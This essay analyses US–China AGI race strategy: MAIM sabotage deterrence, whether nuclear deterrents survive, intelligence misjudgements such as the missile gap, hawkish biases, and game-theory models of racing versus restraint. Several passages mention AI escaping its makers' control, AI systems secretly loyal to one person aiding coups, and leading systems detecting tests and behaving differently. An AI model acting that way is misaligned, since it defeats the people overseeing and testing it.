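1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even overcome their nuclear deterrents.
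2. Its rivals can't rely on a promise that it won't use this power. They would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI.
3. They are able to stop it, because AI projects need enormous data centres and fragile supply chains.
4. They will therefore sabotage any project that seems close to success, beginning with covert interference and moving on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes.
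5. Each state expects this, so none makes a bid for superintelligence on its own.

The paper predicts that states will threaten sabotage anyway, and it recommends that governments make these threats more predictable by discussing what would provoke an attack, agreeing on a ladder of responses and allowing inspections.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that the two differ and compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because Iran has no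 nuclear weapons.

Critics have also asked how a state would know when to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose acting when AI systems begin doing AI research entirely on their own. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier threshold. They add that a threshold needn't be exact. Nobody has taken down the US power grid, even though the United States has never specified which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response.

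That example shows that vague threats can work, but a blackout is easier to notice than progress inside a data centre. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no obvious moment to strike. If he is right, slower progress would give a rival more time to respond but also make it harder to say when a response was justified.

This uncertainty makes escalation more likely. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warned that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, whether or not states adopt MAIM, and that agreed steps would at least give the other side a warning before anyone fired a missile. They have a point, since governments will spy on each other's projects and plan to disrupt them regardless. But they also want such attacks to become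 more accepted, which would remove one of the current restraints on governments.

The critics also doubt that sabotage would work. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise the weaknesses of today's projects, including lax security and data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. These weaknesses may not last. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone.

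Even successful sabotage might not deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues observed that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still help by pushing states towards less alarming methods and making them spend money on protection. They also expect a state to hold back if it sees that its rivals are prepared to go further. But that means the threat is a strong deterrent only if everyone fears a war rather than just the loss of a project.

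Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that each protect and disperse its own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, however fast the race moves. But Hendrycks and colleagues would rather leave data centres exposed, because a rival might interpret heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. A donor who funds data-centre security is therefore supporting the first position over that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

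Better relations would ease only some of the pressure to attack, by making it easier to believe a rival's promises about how it will use its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even allies would have reason to fear an AI that escaped its makers' control, though friendly governments might find it easier to discuss that fear.

### Would nuclear deterrents survive?

MAIM and the case for racing both assume that the first superintelligence could leave other countries defenceless. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in a chapter for Perry World House and RAND. His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. It would be nearly helpless against a determined great power if it had neither nuclear weapons nor another great power's protection. Its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, because it could destroy an attacker's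 cities without first defeating the attacker's army. A rival that used AGI to become a hundred times richer would still face that threat.

To escape it, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon doubts that AGI could make either reliable. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could fully rehearse. The defender could also add decoys or move its weapons at random, and an AI couldn't predict random movements. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb delivered by underwater drone or hidden in a shipment of illegal drugs.

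If Fearon is right, a nuclear power would have much less to fear from losing the race, and so less reason to attack its rival or build AGI for domination. In the race models, this would count as lower enmity, even if the rivals were no friendlier towards each other.

His argument has limits, some of which he states himself. It covers only nuclear-armed states, and most countries have no nuclear weapons. AGI could still help a state take territory that matters less to its rival, and he discusses how better targeting might help China attack Taiwan. If AGI made existing nuclear forces more vulnerable, states might respond with dangerous measures such as hiding bombs inside each other's countries. He also takes no position on AI that acts against its owners.

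Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anyone can say what superintelligence couldn't do. They compare people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't identify a flaw in Fearon's reasoning about submarines or decoys. They also reply that leaders who fear a disarming strike may be quick to shoot in a crisis, even if such a strike is impossible. If Fearon's argument holds up, donors might therefore do some good by helping officials in both countries examine it.

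### Does the kind of government matter more?

Another view is that a government's aims depend mainly on its political system. An authoritarian state would build AGI for control even in a peaceful world, and a democracy would use it more decently even in a hostile one. If so, who wins matters more than how fierce the race is. In discussing this view, Rendall and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 urged the United States to stay well ahead. He feared, among other things, that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent.

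Some historical evidence supports this view, since the United States and the Soviet Union behaved very differently under the same rivalry. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme.

But the same government can change its aims when hostility rises. In September 1939 President Roosevelt appealed to the countries at war in Europe not to bomb civilians. In March 1945, while he was still president, American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000 people. Total war is an extreme case, and a tense peace might change a government's aims much less. Still, it is hard to argue that democratic institutions determine what a frightened country will do with a powerful weapon.

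AGI could change a country's form of government. Rendall and colleagues answer Aschenbrenner by noting that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. Fearon similarly thinks nobody could safely trust even their own leaders with godlike powers, and he cites research on coups in which AI systems are secretly loyal to one person. Today a would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials who will obey, but sufficiently capable AI could replace many of them.

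Hostility adds to this danger by encouraging secrecy, and fewer people can find out whom the AI obeys in a secret project. So even a donor who thinks that the kind of government matters most has some reason to want better relations. They could also fund legal and technical checks on who may give an AGI orders. Those checks would be valuable in whichever country built AGI first, although an outside charity probably has a much better chance of securing them in the United States than in China.

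## Judging how rivalry distorts judgement

A government racing to build AGI may think its rival is more hostile or further ahead than it is, or think its own AI is safer than it is. Tomasik worried mainly about governments failing to see the risks of the technology, but most research on how conflict affects judgement is about misjudging rivals. That research supports him only if hostility makes such mistakes more common or more harmful, since friendly governments make mistakes too.

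### Spirals and failed deterrence

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis described two opposite ways states can blunder into war. In the spiral model, each side mistakes the other's defensive steps for aggression. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a state punishes its rival, expecting better behaviour, but the rival becomes angry or frightened and acts more aggressively. The state concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds more, until two countries with only minor differences are close to war.

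In the deterrence model, weakness invites attack. A state makes a concession, expecting goodwill in return, but the rival thinks its threats produced the concession and so makes more threats. When the state then stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it is serious and goes too far.

A trade dispute from 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell whether the spiral model or the deterrence model applies. In late September the United States extended its trade blacklists to many more companies. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, and the next day Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. By November both governments had suspended their new controls for a year. The escalation looks like a spiral, and mutual concessions ended it. But an official in Beijing could equally conclude that threatening to cut off rare earths had made Washington back down. The deterrence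 model would then predict more threats.

The handout suggests several questions for deciding which model applies:

- Does the rival want more than it admits, and does it see itself as an aggressor? One that knows it is an aggressor will take concessions as weakness. One that thinks it is acting in self-defence may find firmness frightening.
- Does the rival think its demands are legitimate? If so, refusing them is more dangerous.
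- How strong is it? A strong state is more likely to think that its threats worked.
- Would the concession help it to take more later?

For AI chips, the answers conflict. China considers its demand for chips legitimate, which favours concessions. But China is also strong, and chips would add to its power, which favours firmness. This may be why Good Authority, a political science site, finds little guidance in the literature on when each model applies. Sharing safety knowledge is easier to justify, because a method for noticing that an AI is evading its controls would add much less to a rival's ability to threaten others than a shipment of chips would.

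Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, distinguishes spirals caused by misperception from those caused by the security dilemma, in which a state makes no mistake but knowingly protects itself in ways that also endanger others. Talks that clear up misunderstandings can help with misperception, but they would do much less for two governments that already understand each other and are still afraid.

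### Biases that favour hawks

In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) argue that common psychological biases make hawkish advice more persuasive than it deserves to be. They list seven biases, and nearly all the evidence comes from experiments unrelated to war.

One such distortion is overconfidence. In one survey, 94% of university professors rated themselves better teachers than the average at their institution. People who had started small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, though only about a third of such businesses succeed. In a war game, players who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident, but this result was statistically significant only for men.

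People also attribute others' behaviour too much to character and too little to circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really believed. They largely went by the essay, even when they knew the writer had not chosen which side to take. Between enemies this error becomes selective. Political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria blamed their adversaries' hostile acts on character but put friendly ones down to circumstances. An enemy will struggle to earn trust if others explain its good behaviour this way.

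The reverse mistake is to assume that one's own intentions are obvious. In 1950, American-led forces in Korea advanced towards the Chinese border. Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, thought China had no reason to see them as a threat. China had warned that it would intervene, and it did, sending hundreds of thousands of troops.

Three of the biases concern losses and certainty:

- People feel losses more strongly than gains. Students who had just received a mug wanted $7.12 on average to give it up, while others valued the same mug at $3.50. In talks on mutual arms cuts, each side may therefore feel that it is giving up more than it gets.
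- People gamble to avoid a sure loss. Most prefer a 90% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900, though the average loss is the same. A government that is sure it is losing a race may gamble on safety for the same reason.
- People treat a conditional certainty as a real one. Israeli hawks opposed returning the Sinai to Egypt because it would be valuable in a war, and paid too little attention to whether returning it would make war less likely. A lead in AI could mislead officials in the same way, if they think about its value in a conflict and forget that the effort to gain it might cause one.

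The last bias is reactive devaluation, which means valuing a proposal less because an adversary made it. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when researchers told them it came from the Palestinians.

Only some of this supports Tomasik's argument. Reactive devaluation needs an adversary, and the error about character changes direction depending on whether people like the person they are judging. Better relations should reduce both. A tense race is also stressful, and stress makes people prefer strategies that make them feel in control, even when the results are worse. But professors can be overconfident without having enemies, and a laboratory in a peaceful world could still overestimate its ability to control its AI.

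### How far to trust the psychology

Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision, and that they found no deep reason why the biases should favour hawks. Some of the evidence may also not apply to national leaders and diplomats. Japanese participants in one study were much less prone to unrealistic optimism than Canadians, so leaders in Beijing might be less prone to it than American leaders. Experienced traders show little of the usual aversion to losses, and the same may be true of experienced diplomats.

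Critics made stronger objections to the short 2007 article in which Kahneman and Renshon first presented the idea. According to Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007), the journalist Matthew Continetti replied that doves have the same biases, since they take a rival's docility at face value just as hawks do its hostility. Continetti also complained, in a passage quoted on the blog Chicago Boyz, that the article examined only four biases closely and mentioned only three experiments. The longer version answers the complaint about evidence but only partly answers the one about doves. In it, Kahneman and Renshon accept that European politicians in the 1930s should have blamed Hitler's behaviour more on his character and less on Germany's circumstances.

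In *Do Biases Favor Hawks?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether overconfidence might still benefit a country even if war is bad for the world, since it probably helped our ancestors more than it hurt them. That is a fair question about ordinary wars, but it is less relevant to AGI because a catastrophe would also destroy the country whose overconfidence caused it.

Making decisions in groups, as governments do, may not correct the mistakes of individuals. In three large experiments, *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022) found that groups were as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader. Diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people.

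Training is not a reliable remedy either. In Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, Renshon describes an experiment in which negotiators who had learned about overconfidence became less overconfident and did much better. In another experiment, people who were taught about the error of blaming others' behaviour on their character made that error more often afterwards. Asking people to spend several minutes imagining the other players' motives also made them more suspicious. A workshop at which American officials speculate about China, with nobody from China present, could do more harm than good.

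### The fear of a German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of extremely powerful bomb might be possible, and hinting that Germany was interested. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December. But in 1942 Germany decided against an all-out attempt to build one, after its physicists said it would take years. Germany spent roughly $2 million on nuclear research during the war, about a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion, and never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

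In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos the following month, and is the only scientist known to have quit because Germany was no longer a competitor. In August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, which had never been close to building one.

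Although the Americans were wrong about Germany, they weren't necessarily biased. Even a 10% chance that Hitler would get the bomb first could have justified the project in 1942. More worryingly, good evidence about Germany later changed almost nothing. By then officials wanted the bomb to end the war with Japan and to strengthen their position against the Soviet Union, and they had to justify spending $2 billion. Correcting a false belief about a rival may do far more good before a large programme exists than afterwards.

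### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In July 1955, Western observers at a Moscow air show counted 28 of the new Soviet Bison bombers. According to the usual account, the Soviet air force had only 18 there and flew ten of them past twice. American analysts soon forecast that the Soviet Union would have between 500 and 800 heavy bombers by about 1960, and Congress added roughly $900 million to the Air Force's budget. Photographs of Soviet airfields taken by U-2 spy planes later showed far fewer bombers than expected. In 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers, while the United States had more than 500 B-52s alone.

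The missile gap followed the same course, with larger errors. These are the figures from official US intelligence estimates:

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could reach 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers in service |

The true figure in 1961 was four. The estimate fell sharply in September of that year, largely because American satellites had begun to photograph possible missile sites.

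The 1958 figure described what Soviet industry could build, but many Americans treated it as a forecast of what the Soviet Union would build. Donors should watch for the same mistake in claims about China, since a country may be able to build AGI by a certain date without planning to.

Hostility was only one cause of the error. The US Air Force, which stood to gain the most from a missile gap, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones. All three faced the same enemy, so their disagreement probably came partly from their budget interests. Still, hostility made the guessing necessary, since the United States didn't need spy planes to count the bombers of an ally like Britain.

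Revealing the truth also carried risks. In October 1961 the US government announced that it was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons, which exposed Khrushchev's boasts. Some historians think this helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba a year later.

### A rival that was closer than it looked

American officials made the opposite mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb. In 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build one. By July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, before analysts had confirmed the test, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

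The Americans were hostile to the Soviet government but still underestimated its abilities. They didn't know how much the physicist Klaus Fuchs had told Soviet intelligence, and they thought the Soviet Union could find less uranium than it did. Their surprise at the first Soviet atomic test then helped persuade Truman to order work on the hydrogen bomb, so underestimating the Soviet Union didn't slow the race for long.

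Analysts may also overcorrect. In the 1970s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared past American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers with what the Soviet Union had built, and found that the forecasts were too low for much of the 1960s. Donors therefore can't discount what officials say on the assumption that they always exaggerate. Van Evera notes in *What Were They Thinking?* that exaggerating or underestimating a rival's hostility can cause war, but that misperception sometimes prevents war, because a state that doesn't know it is in danger may not attack. Officials who dismiss AGI as science fiction could likewise be delaying a race.

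### What secrecy does

Secrecy leaves each side guessing about the other, as the bomber and missile gaps show. It also means fewer people at home can notice a mistake. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, later recalled that the army had not let most of the staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant learn how a bomb worked. A visiting physicist, Emilio Segrè, found that they were handling uranium solutions without knowing that water reduces the amount needed to start a chain reaction. Los Alamos had to insist that the army let Feynman explain the danger to the staff.

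Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to have similar effects. Secrecy would make it harder to debate the risks in public, and the United States and China would find it much harder to work together on essential safety research. Bostrom also worried that rival teams wouldn't share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that secrecy would slow progress on capabilities too, which leaves the net effect unclear.

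For example, suppose AGI requires 100 capability discoveries. Two teams each make ten of these a year, along with two safety discoveries, and neither team duplicates the other's discoveries.

| What the teams share | Years until AGI | Safety discoveries each team knows by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5 | 20 |
| Nothing | 10 | 20 |
| Safety discoveries only | 10 | 40 |
| Capability discoveries only | 5 | 10 |

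If the teams share nothing, they take twice as long to build AGI as they would if they shared everything, but they know just as much about safety when it arrives. On these assumptions, Tomasik is right that general secrecy needn't make AGI less safe. The effect on safety depends on whether knowledge about safety or about capabilities spreads more easily. The worst outcome is that capabilities knowledge spreads more easily, and spying makes this more likely because a government that steals its rival's research will probably look for whatever makes AI more powerful. Sharing only safety work would be best, but it is hard to separate from capabilities work because some of it also makes AI more useful.

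The example leaves out researchers who work for neither team. Ten years would give them more time than five, which favours secrecy, but they can't study systems they can't access. The example also counts discoveries regardless of whether they are correct, and an error that outsiders would have caught could matter more than several missing discoveries.

### Why AI is harder to assess than missiles

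Satellites settled the argument about missiles because launch sites are large and each holds a known number of missiles. A satellite can also photograph a data centre, but the picture won't show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Counting models makes little sense either, because a finished model can be copied.

Testing is an alternative, but Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise, unscientific and often wrong. They also note that leading AI systems can frequently detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. And a government can't test a model that its rival keeps secret.

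This uncertainty could lead two states into a war that each expects to win. It also weakens threats. Jervis argues in *Deterrence and Perception* that deterrence can fail when the two sides disagree about how much a punishment would hurt or how likely it is. A threat to sabotage a rival's AI programme will do little to deter a rival that believes its defences are good. Advanced AI might eventually help by monitoring agreements and reducing misperception, as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge, but it could also flood officials with deceptive information during a crisis.

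Governments may also misjudge their own systems, in which case competition can do harm without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose five teams each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one team makes this mistake. Rendall and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious team decides the outcome for everyone. Better relations would do little to help unless the teams also compared their evidence before releasing anything.

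### How Americans and Chinese misread each other now

There is little direct evidence on how well American and Chinese AI experts understand each other, and much of it consists of arguments about terminology. If American readers take *tongyong rengong zhineng* to mean AGI when Beijing means general-purpose AI, they would mistake an industrial plan for a bid for dominance. If they make the opposite mistake, they could miss a real bid. Similarly, the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" loosely, and Chinese analysts who take the phrase literally could conclude that the US government is preparing to build machines that outclass every human.

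There are signs that Americans sometimes overestimate China and sometimes underestimate it. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's warnings about China to past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats, as the Air Force did with missiles. But on 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, largely because the progress of DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had surprised investors. Investors aren't intelligence analysts, and they were also reacting to how cheaply DeepSeek seemed to train its models. Still, their surprise suggests that many well-informed Americans had underestimated DeepSeek, even though it published its work openly.

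A better test would be to ask experts in both countries how soon they expect AGI, how dangerous they think it is and whether their government is racing to build it. They would then predict the other side's answers. If each side predicted more reckless answers than the other gave, that would be some evidence of a spiral, though people may not answer honestly. If the predictions were accurate, a donor would have less reason to fund dialogues to correct misunderstandings.

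## Deciding whether a state gains by racing or by agreeing

Two governments that judged each other perfectly might still race if each would rather win alone than have both hold back. Better relations can't produce restraint that governments don't want. Researchers disagree about what governments want, or would want if they understood the risks, and usually frame the disagreement as a choice between two simple game-theory models.

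### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In both games, each of two states chooses either to restrain its work on AGI or to race. The numbers are illustrative and show how much the states value each outcome, with this state's payoff first and its rival's second.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for a state is to race alone:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
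| This state races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), which is 3p + 1. Racing is better by 1 whatever p is, so no level of trust makes holding back worthwhile. Both states race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

Enforcement can change this. If other countries could impose a penalty of 2 on a state that races alone, racing alone would be worth only 2. In a long contest, the rival can impose the penalty itself by going back to racing. But that threat fails if racing alone brings lasting dominance, because the rival can no longer punish the state that raced.

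In a trust dilemma, mutual restraint is the best outcome, and racing alone comes second:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| This state races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Restraint is still worth 3p, but racing is now worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore the better choice if the rival is more than 50% likely to hold back. A good result still isn't guaranteed, since two states that expect each other to race will both race.

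Hostility makes restraint harder. A government that dreads what its rival would do with AGI might value restraining alone at −2 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 3p − 2(1 − p), and it is the better choice only if p is above 75%. Hostility probably also lowers p, the government's confidence that its rival will show restraint. Better relations would help on both counts. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, they would help only if they made a solo victory less attractive than mutual restraint.

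The two states may also rank the outcomes differently. If Beijing would be content with mutual restraint but Washington wants to win alone, Washington will race and Beijing will race in response.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for racing in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition beat an Iraqi army of about the same size, then the world's fourth-largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

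He also thinks a lead makes AGI safer. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at the most dangerous point to make sure it can control its AI, but a country two months ahead would have no such margin. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because a government that takes AGI seriously enough to fear it will also want the power it brings, and breaking the treaty would be too easy. He wants democracies to get well ahead first instead, and then impose safety rules on everyone else. He compares this to nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for restraint.

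Dario Amodei made a related argument in January 2025, when he defended chip export controls after DeepSeek released its R1 model. He said that if China couldn't get enough chips, the United States and its allies would have a lead they could use to work on safety. Amodei has since suggested slowing AI development, but the argument still matters, partly because the lead would come from slowing China.

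Suppose the United States is on course to build AGI in 2030 and China in 2031. If export controls delay China until 2032, American companies can spend another year on safety and keep the lead they had. If the United States instead speeds up and could finish in 2029, it also gains a year, but it has to stop and use that year for safety. If China speeds up in response, the lead is back to one year and both countries have a year less to prepare.

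The lead would also have to survive spying. Aschenbrenner himself warned in 2024 that China could easily steal the most important algorithms from American laboratories, or even a finished AGI. DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI in four months, apparently without theft. If that is typical, the American lead is much closer to his two months than to his two years.

Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for speed in the Perry World House and RAND collection. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because neither side knows what the other can do or what would provoke it. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten this period, provided governments could see roughly how far their rivals had got. AGI might then help governments forecast how a rival would react to sanctions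 or a blockade.

That condition is hard to meet, since a state that thinks it is racing has good reason to hide its progress. Kreps concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma. Her history partly contradicts her argument, because the Korean and Cuban crises both came after the Soviet Union had the bomb. The argument also depends on AGI being 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period to shorten. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, speeding up would remove little uncertainty and use up most of the time left for testing.

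### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman accept that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Their "Manhattan trap" is that this very advantage makes racing self-defeating.

They begin with the risk of war. A rival that expects to become defenceless may attack first, and they see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of that:

- The rival doesn't realise what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
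- The United States keeps its project secret. That is unlikely, because data centres, power use and the movements of researchers are hard to hide.
- The rival expects to win. But then the race must be close, and the safety margin that was supposed to justify racing has gone.

Better security doesn't solve the problem, because China keeps up if it can steal American research and is more tempted to attack if it can't. American rhetoric may make this worse. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei has written of democracies using AI for "robust military superiority" and of an "eternal 1991", which gives Beijing and Moscow a clear reason to worry.

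Even a country that avoids war has to keep control of its AI. A superintelligence could beat every other army and AI system only if it improved faster than rivals could copy it. Methods for controlling it would then have to work on systems far more capable than any that researchers had tested them on. If the methods did work, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over China.

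Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed governments face a trust dilemma, and that inspections could be "far from perfect" and still support an agreement. How imperfect they could be depends on numbers that nobody knows. In the paper's illustrative matrix, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0, so restraint is the better choice even if the rival is just 11% likely to hold back. But the paper also describes a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers a Chinese success as bad as losing control, and cares only about avoiding those two outcomes, it will build, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. A government that is confident it can control its own superintelligence therefore needs much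 better inspections than one that isn't.

*Against racing to AGI* reaches the same conclusion in steps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma that represents the case for racing, then change one payoff at a time. The last column below follows from their numbers:

| Step | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
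| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Winning is less decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100%, and then only a tie |
| Cooperation brings more benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

They assign a lower value to mutual racing because they count at least five ways AGI could cause a catastrophe: AI seizing power, misuse by people, preventive war, a series of shocks that adds up to a collapse, and a gradual transfer of control to machines. Solving alignment would directly address only the first. The others also need laws, institutions and agreements, which take time however fast the technology moves.

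They also answer the argument that safety researchers need to study the most advanced systems. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. A test for dangerous behaviour is also of little use to a developer that would fall too far behind if it stopped when the test found some.

They doubt that winning would be decisive because a large lead is hard to keep. An AI at level 30 on some scale of capability might overwhelm one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Rivals could also catch up through theft. They note that leading AI companies are generally rated at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only the highest level would stop a determined state from stealing a model. An intelligence explosion could create a large lead quickly, but it would also make losing control of the AI more likely, and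 if that happened, no country would have an advantage.

These are good reasons to think racing is worse than its supporters claim, but they don't turn the table into a trust dilemma. Only the last step does that, by raising the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify that increase mainly by the benefits of working together, such as shared safety research and common testing rules. They intend the numbers to show only an order of preference, but even the order depends on this step. So their case for cooperation assumes that cooperation would work fairly well. They also decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, which is the situation many supporters of racing believe they are in.

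### When the size of the disaster doesn't matter

Tan (2025, revised May 2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. In this model, a state may deploy first no matter how large the possible disaster is, contrary to a common intuition.

Suppose AGI would be worth 40 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying costs 10 and carries a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each state 200.

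- The leader has an 80% chance of gaining 40, which is worth 32. It pays the cost of 10, and its expected loss from disaster is 40. Its total is −18.
- The follower gains nothing and pays nothing, but it suffers the same expected loss from disaster. Its total is −40.

Each state would rather lead than follow, although leading leaves it worse off than if nobody had built AGI. If the disaster does 400 in harm instead of 200, the leader expects −58 and the follower −80. The gap is still 22 because the disaster hurts both equally. Tan calls the range in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It covers any AGI worth between 12.5 and 62.5 when the disaster does 200 in harm, and extends to 112.5 when the harm is 400.

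A state that believes its own AI is safer has more reason to go first. If it thinks its rival's AI has a 30% chance of causing the disaster instead of 20%, the advantage of leading grows by 20 in the first example, and by 40 if the disaster would mean a loss of 400. Both states can believe their own AI is safer, and those most afraid of a catastrophe will feel the most pressure to go first.

These results assume that if one state waits, the other deploys, because Tan compares only leading with following. If both states can wait, and doing so is worth 0 to each, the first example becomes a trust dilemma. Racing alone is worth −18, restraining alone −40, and mutual racing −29 if each state has an even chance of being first. Restraint is then the better choice if the rival is more than 38% likely to hold back. If the disaster means a loss of 400, the threshold falls to 16%, so a bigger disaster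 does favour restraint when both states can wait.

Tan recognises that timing matters, and contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, in which states choose before the race begins. In the RAND model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI would outweigh the advantage of being first. On this view, an agreement is far easier to reach before each government assumes the other is about to deploy.

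Tan is sceptical of voluntary pauses, because they don't change what a state gains by winning, and prefers that states share the value of AGI. If each state got half of that value whoever built it, neither would gain by going first. In the first example, guaranteeing the follower about 44% would be enough to delay deployment until it benefited the two states combined. Rivals would find it hard to believe a promise that large. Tan also considers requiring a huge deposit from whichever state deploys first, but admits that the ideal sum, twice the cost of a global catastrophe, is impossible.

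### When a pause serves both states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) does allow both states to hold back. Each state either pauses, which removes all danger, or races, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The 15% is a rough figure based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −C. In the harshest version, losing safely is worth 0, so C is the gap between defeat and catastrophe divided by the gap between victory and defeat.

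With two equally capable states and little uncertainty about the technology, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Whether that is worth the risk depends on C:

| How bad a catastrophe is (C) | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect |

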